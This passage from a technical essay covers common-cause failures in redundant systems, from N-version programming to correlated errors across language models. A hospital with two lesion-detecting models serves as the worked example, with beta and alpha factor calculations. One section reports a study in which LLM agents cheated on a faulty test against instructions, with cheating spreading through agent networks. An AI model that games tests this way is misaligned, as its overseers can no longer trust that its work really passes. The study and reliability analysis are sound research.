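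The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. In the original paper, they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and came to a similar view. They saw clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more.

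Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to fail on the hard ones. Let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions chosen separately both fail on that input with probability t(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

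P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

The term (E[t])² is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance, Var(t), measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so the versions fail independently only in that case.

Suppose the hospital's models behave like two versions in this sense. For 90% of lesions, each model has a 0.01 chance of a miss, and for the other 10%, a 0.41 chance.

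- Average miss rate: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05
- Joint miss rate: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169

Each model still misses 5% of lesions on average, but both miss the same lesion nearly seven times as often as the 0.0025 in the fault tree. If model A has missed a lesion, the lesion is probably a hard one, so model B will miss it 34% of the time instead of 5%. A third model of the same kind would also help less than expected, since all three would miss 0.0069 of lesions, compared with 0.000125 if their failures were independent.

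The average alone doesn't determine the joint rate. With the milder split in earlier sections, in which a model misses 2% of ordinary lesions and 32% of unusual ones, the average is still 0.05 but the joint rate is 0.0106.

The model describes an average over all the versions that teams might build, so it can't give the joint failure rate for one particular pair. Nor can anyone measure t(x) for every input. Debugging makes each version more reliable but can also make the versions more alike, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines. If two teams repair their models with the same test set, the remaining errors may be the ones that the test set can't reveal.

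Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficult inputs, and a covariance replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

A covariance can be negative, so in theory two versions can fail together less often than if they were independent. Suppose that a tenth of lesions are hard for model A and a different tenth are hard for model B, and that each model again misses 41% of the lesions that are hard for it and 1% of the rest. The joint miss rate is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.0009. Each model still misses 5% of lesions, but both miss the same lesion about a third as often as independent models would. It is difficult to find two methods whose weaknesses differ.

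### Questions that every model gets wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that their errors were substantially correlated, meaning that pairs of models erred on the same questions more often than they would if their errors were independent. The correlation was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same provider. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that even models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

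Both studies compare models two at a time, but Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. Chen writes this rate as β, but it isn't the beta factor. The largest group had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Models | Questions that all got wrong | All-wrong rate (95% interval) |
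|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 0.052 (0.030 to 0.081) |
| MATH-Hard, harder problems of the same kind | 67 | 13 of 298 | 0.044 (0.023 to 0.073) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 0.079 (0.026 to 0.176) |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0 (up to 0.03) |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 0.127 (0.062 to 0.220) |

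The last two rows show how much the form of the question matters. If 52 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is less than one in a million. A multiple-choice test can make a group of models look safer than it is, because one model's lucky guess counts as a correct answer. The free-response figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Five language models judged those answers, and the number of questions that every tested model got wrong ranges from 3 to 19, depending on how many judges must accept an answer.

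The all-wrong rate limits any system that picks one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model. On MATH-500, no such system could have exceeded 94.8%, while the best single model scored 83.6%. A system can close that gap only by identifying which model to trust. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen trained a program to choose among them, and it achieved only 9% of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero. The hospital avoids this problem by keeping every lesion that either model finds, but it also keeps both models' false alarms.

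Chen left out variants designed for long reasoning, and newer models have come out since June 2026, so 5.2% is a poor estimate for the strongest current models. The more lasting result is that standard statistical models underestimated how often all the tested models were wrong together. Fitted to the pairwise correlations on MATH-500, they predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1% to 2.3%, less than half the observed rate.

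### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

A small example, adapted from Chen's proof, shows why no formula based on pairs can fix the all-wrong rate. Three models answer four questions, and the table lists which models get each one wrong:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | None | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Group 2 | A, B and C | A | B | C |

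In both groups, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But at least one model in group 1 answers each question correctly, while every model in group 2 gets question 1 wrong. An analyst with only the correlations couldn't tell the groups apart.

The gap tends to grow with the number of models. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and each errs independently on 10% of the rest. Two models are both wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² = 0.0595 of the questions. With ten models the rate is almost exactly 0.05, and adding more cannot bring it below that. The usual statistical models for pairwise correlations have no such floor, so their predictions keep falling towards zero as the group grows. In Chen's data, the predictions were accurate for two models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all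 67.

A reviewer of such a prediction should also check how the analyst calculated the correlation. Chen used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right or wrong mark as the result of a hidden continuous score. An earlier version of the analysis used the ordinary correlation of the marks in the same formula and predicted an all-wrong rate of 0.0016. The actual rate was 32 times that prediction, but about 2.5 times the prediction based on the tetrachoric correlation.

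For models A and B alone, the joint miss rate equals the all-wrong rate, so a pairwise measurement is enough. When the analyst adds the physician, a patient goes undiagnosed only if all three miss the lesion, so a pairwise measurement is no longer enough.

### How much voting helps

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Lyzr propose giving each small task to several models and taking a vote. They calculate that if five models each have a 5% error rate and fail independently, the vote will be wrong 0.11% of the time. They justify independence by the use of different random seeds and sampling settings, though they also discuss what happens without it. Under the hospital's split between easy and hard cases, five models with the same 5% average would produce a wrong majority 3.3% of the time, about 30 times as often. Voting would still be slightly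 better than using one model.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, applied the N-version idea to twelve language models instead of students. The models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs. If one program fails 5 of 20 tests and another fails 4, the expected number of shared failures under independence is 5 × 4 / 20 = 1. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this formula predicts, compared with 72% on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

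Individual programs solved their problem completely 88% of the time. A vote among three raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%. The table shows these gains as a share of what independent failures would have given:

| Programs in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

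Changing the prompt made little difference. Even the best pair of models, at 97%, didn't beat the best single model, at 98%. Some of the twelve models were small or already old, so current ones may give different figures. A team can easily run the same check on its own models before paying for five of them.

The formula for shared failures treats every test as equally difficult, so a high overlap may come from hard tests, from shared mistakes or from both. Nogueira and colleagues therefore read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had made the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. Programs that share a weakness can thus look diverse on a small test set.

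Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim's and Goel's groups found that errors were more correlated among more capable models. The difference may come from the tasks, since writing a program allows more varied approaches than answering a multiple-choice question. Neither pattern is a safe guide for choosing a backup model on a new task.

Running the same model many times helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that people can only guess at, and collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. They divided each error into the model's average error on that question and the random variation between its answers. Averaging many answers reduces only the random variation. For the typical model, the average error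 on each question accounted for 90.6% of the variance.

Let ρ be this share and N the number of answers. The number of independent answers that would be equally useful is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With N = 30 and ρ = 0.906, N_eff is 1.1, so thirty runs provide barely more information than one. Teams of thirty had 1.7% less error than the typical model, while independent answers with no shared bias would have had 74% to 79% less. Letting the agents debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. A monitoring system that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore have assigned the answers higher confidence after the debate without justification.

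Mixing five models of similar accuracy worked better, with an error 6.6% below the average for teams made from only one of the five, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. These were small models, run without their reasoning modes, on a task where exact answers are rarely possible. A stronger model that can look up the answer might behave differently.

### Predicting shared errors from unrelated text

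A team with dozens of candidate models may not have enough labelled data to test every combination. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to narrow the list using the models' ordinary answers to unrelated questions. Tieman and Markou collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a standard program. If two models' texts compress much better together than separately, the models share patterns of writing. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison with the bytes shuffled and subtracted the value this predicted.

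Pairs of models with less in common chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks that Tieman and Markou tested. The average correlation was −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their answers. When they used this measure to select groups of five models, majority voting gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than it did with equally capable groups.

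A correlation of −0.216 is weak, and the benchmarks had short answers that a program could mark. The measure is useful for choosing which models to test together because it needs no labels. However, two models that write very differently can still share a dangerous blind spot.

### Shared causes and spread between agents

Agents can also fail together because they learn from one another. This is called a cascading failure, rather than a common cause failure. A table of joint errors can look the same for both, but they need different remedies.

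Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found both in one series of experiments. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an agent that did so was cheating.

One common cause of the cheating was a sentence in one version of the instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 did, even though they were nominally part of a team. None of these agents had seen another agent cheat, so the shared sentence was enough to make many of them fail together.

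Vaid studied how cheating spreads by building 12 networks of 256 agents and planting one cheat in each. The agents worked in rounds, and each could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

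Copying might not explain all of this difference. For instance, agents were more likely to have a cheating neighbour in later rounds, when they had also seen more honest code fail the faulty test, and Vaid found that seeing honest teammates fail can itself encourage cheating. The controlled experiments are better evidence that cheating spreads, because Vaid changed only what an agent could see. In those experiments, a single accepted cheat in the team's record raised cheating among GPT-4.1 agents from 9% to 86%.

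An analyst can't assume that cheating will spread at the same rate with another model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents in the networks, which all used GPT-5.6 Luna, stopped cheating on a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule.

The experiments suggest a practical way to separate the two mechanisms. An evaluator first runs the agents in isolation, with the same instructions and inputs they will have in use. Any joint failures must then come from something the agents share, such as the prompt, the model or the difficulty of the task. Next, the evaluator lets the agents see each other's work and measures how much joint failures increase. If the agents already fail often in isolation, the prompt needs attention. If most failures appear only after the agents are connected, the problem lies in what they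 pass to each other.

At the hospital, models A and B don't receive each other's output, so a miss by one can't cause a miss by the other. The physician does see the software's list, and the hospital can measure the list's influence by having physicians read comparable sets of scans with and without it.

### Measuring joint errors at the hospital

None of these studies tested redundant image detectors, so the hospital has to measure its own joint miss rate. This matters for any safety case built on two vision models, including the one for the driverless freight train described earlier, where the calculation depends on a test of independence between the detection channels.

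The hospital should run both models on the same held-out scans, which neither vendor used for training or for choosing settings. It has to record each model's result for each lesion, because two separate reports of a 5% miss rate don't show how many lesions both models missed, even if both vendors used the same scans. The sample should also have the same mix of patients as the hospital, or the hospital will have to reweight the results.

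The next step is a joint error table. For 1,000 lesions, it might look like this:

| | B finds the lesion | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds the lesion | 917 | 33 | 950 |
| A misses it | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Two models each missed 50 of 1,000 lesions, and 17 of the missed lesions were the same. If the models failed independently, they would both miss about 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 of the same lesions. The joint miss rate is 0.017, and the error correlation is about 0.3. An analyst can put the joint rate into the fault tree directly or convert it to a beta factor.

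The hospital then divides the table by conditions that it chose in advance, such as the type of lesion, the scanner and the patient group:

| Lesions | Number | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Unusual | 100 | 41 | 41 | 17 | 16.8 |

Within each row, the models fail together about as often as independent models would. The overall dependence comes from the unusual lesions, which are hard for both models, so collecting more examples of them would be a sensible first step. If both models had missed 30 of the unusual lesions, difficulty as measured here would not explain the overlap, and the hospital should look for another coupling factor, such as the training labels. The analyst must choose the conditions before looking at the errors, because if 17 misses are divided in enough ways, some group will look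 alarming by chance.

Each rate needs an interval. For 17 joint misses in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.010 to 0.027, which is 4 to 11 times the rate expected if the models failed independently. The calculation assumes that the 1,000 lesions are separate cases, so ten images of one lesion count as one case. Similarly, Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate their intervals from 529 questions rather than 2.5 million answers.

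Small samples can't establish very low joint rates. If the models had never missed the same lesion, the upper limit would still be 0.0037, so the test couldn't confirm even the rate of 0.0025 assumed in the fault tree. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Showing that a joint rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion representative cases, even if no joint failures occur.

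The same limit affects the physician. If physicians catch 90% of what the software misses, they should overlook about two of the 17 lesions, which is too few to reliably estimate how often they miss them. To get more cases, the hospital could fill the physicians' reading test described earlier with old scans on which both models missed the lesion. It should count the cases in which both models and the physician fail, because tables comparing them two at a time don't determine that number.

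Finally, someone has to check the hospital's answer key. A wrong answer in the key makes every correct model look wrong on the same input, which is the pattern the test is meant to detect. Chen guarded against this in the programming test by keeping only problems on which a known correct program passed. The 17 problems in MATH-500 should be checked in a similar way, because if five had wrong answers, removing them would cut the all-wrong rate from 0.052 to 0.037. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their own answers and flagged 5.5% as possibly wrong. Leaving those out changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so wrong answers in the key weren't the main reason for the shared errors.

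At the hospital, two specialists who haven't seen the models' results should review all 17 joint misses, mixed with other scans. If five turn out to be harmless marks that an annotator labelled as lesions, the joint miss rate falls to 12 in 995, or 0.012. Finding lesions that the annotators never marked still requires the separate relabelling described earlier, which could start with the places where both models reported a lesion.

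## Putting common causes into the failure probability

With the previous section's split between easy and hard lesions, models A and B miss the same lesion with probability 0.0169, far more than the 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 in the hospital's fault tree. Reliability engineers split the failure probability into an independent part and a shared part, because simply replacing 0.0025 with 0.0169 wouldn't show how much of the risk comes from shared causes or what a third model would add.

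### The beta factor model

Let Q be the probability that one component fails. The beta factor, b, is the fraction of Q that the analyst puts down to causes that fail all the redundant components together:

Q = (1 − b)Q + bQ

A redundant pair fails if the shared cause occurs or if both components happen to fail separately, so

P(both fail) ≈ bQ + ((1 − b)Q)².

If b is 0, this is the independent result, Q². If b is 1, it is Q, and the second component is useless.

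For the hospital's models, Q is 0.05 and the joint miss rate is 0.0169. Solving 0.05b + 0.0025(1 − b)² = 0.0169 gives b ≈ 0.31. With b rounded to 0.3, the shared part of Q is 0.015 and each model's independent part is 0.035. The probability that both models miss is then 0.015 + 0.035² = 0.015 + 0.001225 = 0.016225.

The chance that B misses a lesion that A has missed is 0.0169 / 0.05 = 0.34. The beta factor is slightly lower because it excludes lesions that both models miss by coincidence.

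The formula needs a small change if the two models have different miss rates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the beta factor to three language-model agents, takes the shared part as a fraction of the strongest agent's failure probability. If model B missed 10% of lesions instead of 5%, the shared part would still be 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, and the probability that both models miss a lesion would be 0.015 + 0.035 × 0.085 ≈ 0.018.

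### The shared cause as an event in the tree

In the fault tree, the shared part becomes a basic event of its own. Call it S, "a shared cause makes both models miss the lesion", and let A′ and B′ stand for the independent misses. Model A misses the lesion if A′ or S happens, and model B if B′ or S happens. S goes under both models with the same name, as the artefact did in the software's and the physician's branches. Multiplying out and removing the unnecessary combinations gives

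(A′ + S)(B′ + S) = S + A′B′,

and the minimal cut sets of the whole tree are now these:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Missed lesions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C: an artefact hides the lesion | 0.002 | 200 |
| SH: a shared cause defeats both models, and the physician overlooks the lesion | 0.015 × 0.1 | 150 |
| A′B′H: both models miss it separately, and the physician overlooks it | 0.035² × 0.1 | 12 |
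| PH: post-processing drops it, and the physician overlooks it | 0.001 × 0.1 | 10 |
| Total | 0.002 + 0.017225 × 0.1 | 372 |

Lecture slides from NTNU distinguish this kind of event, which lumps several causes together, from explicit events such as a plugged pipe that feeds two pressure sensors. The artefact is also an explicit event. The analyst should name the known causes and use the beta factor for the rest, without counting any cause twice. At the hospital, this means measuring b only on readable scans, because joint misses on scans where a streak hid the lesion would otherwise enter the tree through both S and C.

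The hospital could also replace S with explicit events. A tree with separate branches for ordinary and unusual lesions gives the same joint miss rate of 0.0169 without a beta factor, because the models' misses are roughly independent within each kind of lesion. This is better when the analyst knows which condition makes the models fail together.

### From 55 to 717

The total of 372 still assumes that physicians find 90% of the lesions that both models missed. They may do worse, because people can check less carefully when the software reports nothing. If they miss 30% of these cases, the total is 0.002 + 0.017225 × 0.3 = 0.00717, or 717 in 100,000. The estimate has now gone through four versions:

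| Missed lesions per 100,000 | What changed | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | First estimate | All events are independent, so a physician finds 90% of lesions even under a streak |
| 235 | The artefact appears in both branches | Nobody orders a new scan, and the models miss lesions independently |
| 372 | The models have a beta factor of 0.3 | An empty list doesn't affect the physician, and lesions that are hard for the models are no harder for the physician |
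| 717 | The physician misses 30% when the software is silent | The 30% is right, and it applies equally to shared misses, separate misses and dropped detections |

The scanner, the models and the patients are the same in all four rows. The thirteenfold increase comes entirely from replacing assumptions of independence.

The hospital's priorities change again. At 372, the artefact is still the largest contributor, with 200 missed lesions. At 717, it still contributes 200, but the models' joint misses contribute 487. The joint misses contribute more than the artefact once physicians miss more than about 12% of what the software missed.

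### Why a third model barely helps

Suppose the hospital buys a third model with the same miss rate and the same shared weaknesses. The formula becomes

bQ + ((1 − b)Q)³ = 0.015 + 0.000043 = 0.015043.

Adding a third model nearly eliminates the independent term, but that term was already small. If physicians miss 10%, the total falls from 372 to 360 missed lesions per 100,000, and a fourth model would prevent less than one more. Reducing b from 0.3 to 0.2 would do more, lowering the total to 326 with only two models. Jones similarly finds that adding identical units beyond the second or third usually helps little.

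The rule for combining the models also affects the failure probability. *More Agents, More Reliable?* considers three agents that vote, and counts any two failures as a failure of the system. Under that rule, three of the hospital's models would miss a lesion with probability about 0.0186, which is worse than merging the detections of two models. The paper also adds the failure probability of the voting step, which extra agents can't reduce. Similarly, extra models can't reduce the probability that the hospital's post-processing fails.

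The beta-factor formula assumes that the shared cause defeats every model. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, traces the formula to the nuclear industry in 1974 and describes 20 versions of it. The review reports that the original works well for pairs but predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in systems with more redundancy. In the hospital's example, the formula is too pessimistic if hard lesions make a miss more likely but not certain. With three models, the fraction of lesions that all of them miss is then 0.0069, less than half of the 0.0150 that the beta factor predicts.

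Some evidence suggests that language models share a part of their failure probability that adding more models doesn't remove. Chen found that all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of MATH-500 questions. A Clayton copula, a statistical model that allows for joint extremes, predicted only 2.6%, and on MATH-Hard its prediction was too low by a factor of 6.3. Chen attributes the gap to a set of questions that every model gets wrong. The 5.2% corresponds to bQ in the formula, not b. If a model got 20% of the questions wrong, its b would be 0.052 / 0.2 = 0.26.

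### The alpha factor model

The beta factor is too crude when a common cause can make some components fail but not others. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes six families of failure model that can all have the same beta factor for any two components. In one family, a shock makes the whole group fail, while in another each component has its own chance of surviving the shock. Testing only two components can't distinguish these patterns.

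The alpha factor model uses a separate fraction for each number of failed components. For a group of m components, let n_k be the number of failure events in which exactly k of them fail. Then

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m).

If Q is the failure probability of one component, the probability that a particular set of k components fails together is

Q_k = (k / w_k) × (α_k / α_t) × Q, where α_t = α_1 + 2α_2 + … + mα_m.

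Here w_k is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 failed components from the remaining m − 1. For three components, w_1, w_2 and w_3 are 1, 2 and 1.

Suppose the hospital tests three models on 1,000 lesions, and at least one model misses 106 of them:

| Models that miss the lesion | Lesions | α_k | Calculation | Q_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 69 | 0.651 | (1/1) × (0.651/1.415) × 0.05 | 0.023 |
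| Exactly two | 30 | 0.283 | (2/2) × (0.283/1.415) × 0.05 | 0.010 |
| All three | 7 | 0.066 | (3/1) × (0.066/1.415) × 0.05 | 0.007 |

Each model's probability of missing a lesion is the sum of missing it alone (0.023), with exactly one of the other two (2 × 0.010), and with both (0.007), which comes to 0.05. Entering 0.007 in the tree gives a total of 280 missed lesions per 100,000, compared with 360 under the beta factor. The third model therefore prevents about 90 missed lesions instead of 12, which could change the decision to buy it. But the 0.007 estimate comes from only seven cases, and its 95% interval, about 0.003 to 0.014, only just excludes the beta factor's 0.015.

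Because every model read every lesion, the formula only reproduces the count of 7 in 1,000. It is more useful when a team has records of failures but not of successes, or wants to apply the same pattern to a different miss rate. The hospital's counts already include coincidences, so the analyst shouldn't add another term for three independent misses.

Degonish (2026) notes in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* that the NRC's guidelines have different formulas for staggered and simultaneous tests, so analysts need to check which one applies. A plant that tests one pump each week uses the staggered formula, which leaves out k and α_t. The simultaneous formula applies to three models that read the same scan. Using the staggered formula for them would give 0.066 × 0.05 = 0.0033, less than half the correct figure.

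Neither formula suits a group in which only some components share a cause. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital controls in nuclear plants, describes a version with a separate beta for each shared property. Suppose models A and B have a beta of 0.2 for their shared labels and 0.1 for their shared preprocessing code, and a third model shares only the code. The probability that A and B both miss a lesion is still 0.0162, but the probability that all three miss it is only about 0.0055.

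### Where the figures come from

Nuclear analysts take their alpha factors from a database of real events, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the laboratory updates the factors every five years. The factors depend heavily on the type of component, and the starting estimates for strainers are two to three times the general ones. Common cause failures have become less frequent, which leaves less data for estimating the factors. The database has 164 from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020.

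Industries without such records often use IEC 61508, an international safety standard. According to NTNU, an assessor answers about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity, training and temperature control. The resulting score determines the beta factor, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for control electronics and from 1% to 10% for sensors and actuators.

These figures are far too low for the hospital's models. Even the highest, 10%, would give a joint miss rate of 0.0070, less than half of what the hospital measured. That value matches Jones's estimate that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. Both models failed in 17 of the 83 events in the hospital's test, an alpha factor of 0.205. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives a general starting value of 0.0205 for pairs of nuclear components, which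 is a tenth of the hospital's figure.

The hospital's figure is closer to the 0.219 that Wishart and colleagues report for extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a plant's water intake. They argue that such failures aren't random, so analysts should model them as consequences of the event that caused them. The same argument supports giving unusual lesions their own branch in the tree.

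The checklist wasn't designed for learned models. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao et al., 2026) describes the standard's method as one for hardware-related common causes, and adds that the questions reflect the technology of the time and often produce estimates that are too cautious. In the railway data, most common cause failures came from operations, while the standard concentrates on design. Even where the checklist overstates the risk for railway signals, it can understate the risk for two image detectors because it has no questions about training data or labels.

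A team therefore has to get a model's figures from joint tests, and those figures apply only to the model versions and mix of inputs tested. Suppose an update to both models eliminates misses on easy lesions but doesn't change the miss rate on hard ones. Each model's miss rate falls from 5% to 4.1%, and the joint rate hardly changes, from 0.0169 to 0.0168. Yet b rises from 0.31 to about 0.40, because each model now misses fewer lesions overall but shares almost as many misses with the other. A manager who tracked only b would wrongly conclude that the update had made the models worse.

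A change in the patients can instead raise the joint miss rate while barely changing b. If hard lesions rise from 10% to 30% of cases, b rises only from 0.31 to 0.33, but each model's miss rate rises to 13% and the joint miss rate triples to 0.0505. The hospital should record Q and b together, with the model versions and the case mix.

NTNU points out a related mistake, which is lowering b without also lowering Q. Suppose better labels prevent two thirds of the shared misses, reducing the shared part from 0.015 to 0.005. Each model's miss rate then falls to 0.04, and b becomes 0.125. If the analyst keeps Q at 0.05 and lowers only b, to 0.1, the shared part is right, but the independent part rises from 0.035 to 0.045, as if the repair had introduced new errors.

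A team can report the benefit of redundancy without a beta factor by using a measure Nogueira and colleagues call redundancy effectiveness. If the models were independent, adding B would reduce the miss rate by 0.0475. The actual reduction is 0.0331, so the hospital gets 70% of the expected gain.

### A range instead of a single figure

The joint miss rate in the hospital's test, 17 in 1,000, has a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.027. If each model's miss rate is 5%, b could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.53. Physicians' performance is just as uncertain, so the analyst can calculate the total for both:

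| Joint miss rate of A and B | Physicians miss 10% | Physicians miss 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 310 | 530 |
| 0.016 (b = 0.3) | 372 | 717 |
| 0.027 | 480 | 1,040 |

Suppose the hospital tolerates 500 missed lesions per 100,000. Every figure in the first column meets this limit, and every figure in the second exceeds it. Testing the models on more lesions wouldn't show whether the system meets the limit, but measuring how many lesions physicians miss might. If a report gave only the figure of 372, readers wouldn't know that the system might exceed the limit.

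When data are scarce, the range should also reflect what the analyst believed before the test. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) has the analyst give a lower and an upper expected value for each alpha factor, plus a number s that controls how quickly the data outweigh them. In the simplest version, each expected value t is updated to (n + st) / (N + s), where n of the N failure events are joint failures.

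For example, the hospital might expect a value between 0.02 and 0.5 and set s to 10. Its 17 joint misses in 83 events narrow this range to between 0.18 and 0.24. With only 2 joint misses in 8 events, the range would be 0.12 to 0.39. These ranges bound the best estimate and don't include sampling error.

A very wide range may be useless, and someone who wants a particular decision can quote whichever end supports it. Cautious upper bounds can also mislead, since the NRC warns that uncertainty in these calculations can overstate the potential for common cause failure enough to affect decisions. But a single figure is just as uncertain and doesn't show it, so a range is still better when the report also names the measurement that would narrow it.

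### The case against quantifying

Some of the objections apply even to a carefully chosen range. The nuclear industry has collected failure data for decades, yet Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the alpha factors broken down by cause have an error factor above 20, meaning that the upper end of the estimate's range is more than roughly 20 times its middle value. They say such estimates could "generally be considered undetermined" and want to exclude them from future datasets. They also found that the people coding the events sometimes assigned a joint failure a different cause from its component failures. A hospital with two new models and one test set has much less data than the nuclear industry.

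Shared errors in learned models are also systematic. Whether the annotators skipped faint lesions is a fixed fact, so it makes little sense to ask how often this happens. But patients with faint lesions arrive at some rate, and the hospital can measure how often both models miss those lesions. The objection is stronger for flaws that no test has revealed and for very low failure rates, which experiments can't establish, as Butler and Finelli showed.

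The main reply is that a fault tree without a shared event, which multiplies 0.05 by 0.05, still assumes a value for b. That value is zero, which the hospital's test clearly rules out. An analyst with no data can still vary the shared fraction, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* does. At the hospital, with physicians missing 10%, the total runs from 235 missed lesions per 100,000 when b is 0 to 710 when b is 1. Adding the second model to model A therefore prevents between 0 and 475 missed lesions per 100,000.

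This seems a good enough reason to quantify shared causes when a team is comparing designs or deciding what to measure next, but it doesn't justify claiming that a system meets a very low failure rate. Some causes, such as a deliberate attack, should have no number, because miss rates on ordinary scans are a poor guide to what happens in an attack. The analyst should keep such an event in the tree and mark it "not quantified", because leaving it out would treat its probability as zero.

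## Choosing defences and checking that they are independent

In the hospital's latest estimate, most of the 717 missed lesions per 100,000 are due to either the image artefact or joint misses by the two models. The hospital can try to reduce either, but each defence it adds is another component that may fail for the same reasons as the components it protects.

### The order of defences

There are five kinds of defence, and it makes sense to consider them in this order:

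| Defence | Example at the hospital | Coupling factors it cuts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared cause | Relabel the faint lesions and retrain both models | Labels | Scanner, preprocessing code, base model and any cause nobody has found |
| Separate the components | Run the models on different servers and update them in different weeks | Hosting, update channel | Everything the models have learned |
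| Make them different | Replace model B with one trained on other scans with other labels | Training data, labels, perhaps the base model | Scanner, specification, test set |
| Add a check of another kind | Examine some patients with ultrasound as well | Scanner and everything inside the models | Specification, and any staff who do both examinations |
| Limit the harm | Scan high-risk patients again after six months | None | All of them, but the patient gets another chance |

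Removing the cause is the first defence to try because it adds no new part that can fail. If better labels cut the shared part of the models' miss probability from 0.015 to 0.005, the total would fall from 717 to 417. Adding a third model with the same weaknesses would lower it only to 681. But the hospital can remove only the causes it has found, and it has to relabel the test set too, or it can't tell from its tests whether the repair worked.

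Separation takes little effort and works best against sudden events. Primatech's *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards*, a note for the process industries, suggests servicing a pair of relief valves separately. Staggering software updates works the same way. If model A's new version turned out to be faulty, model B would still be running its old one. Staggering does not help detect lesions that both models have learned to ignore.

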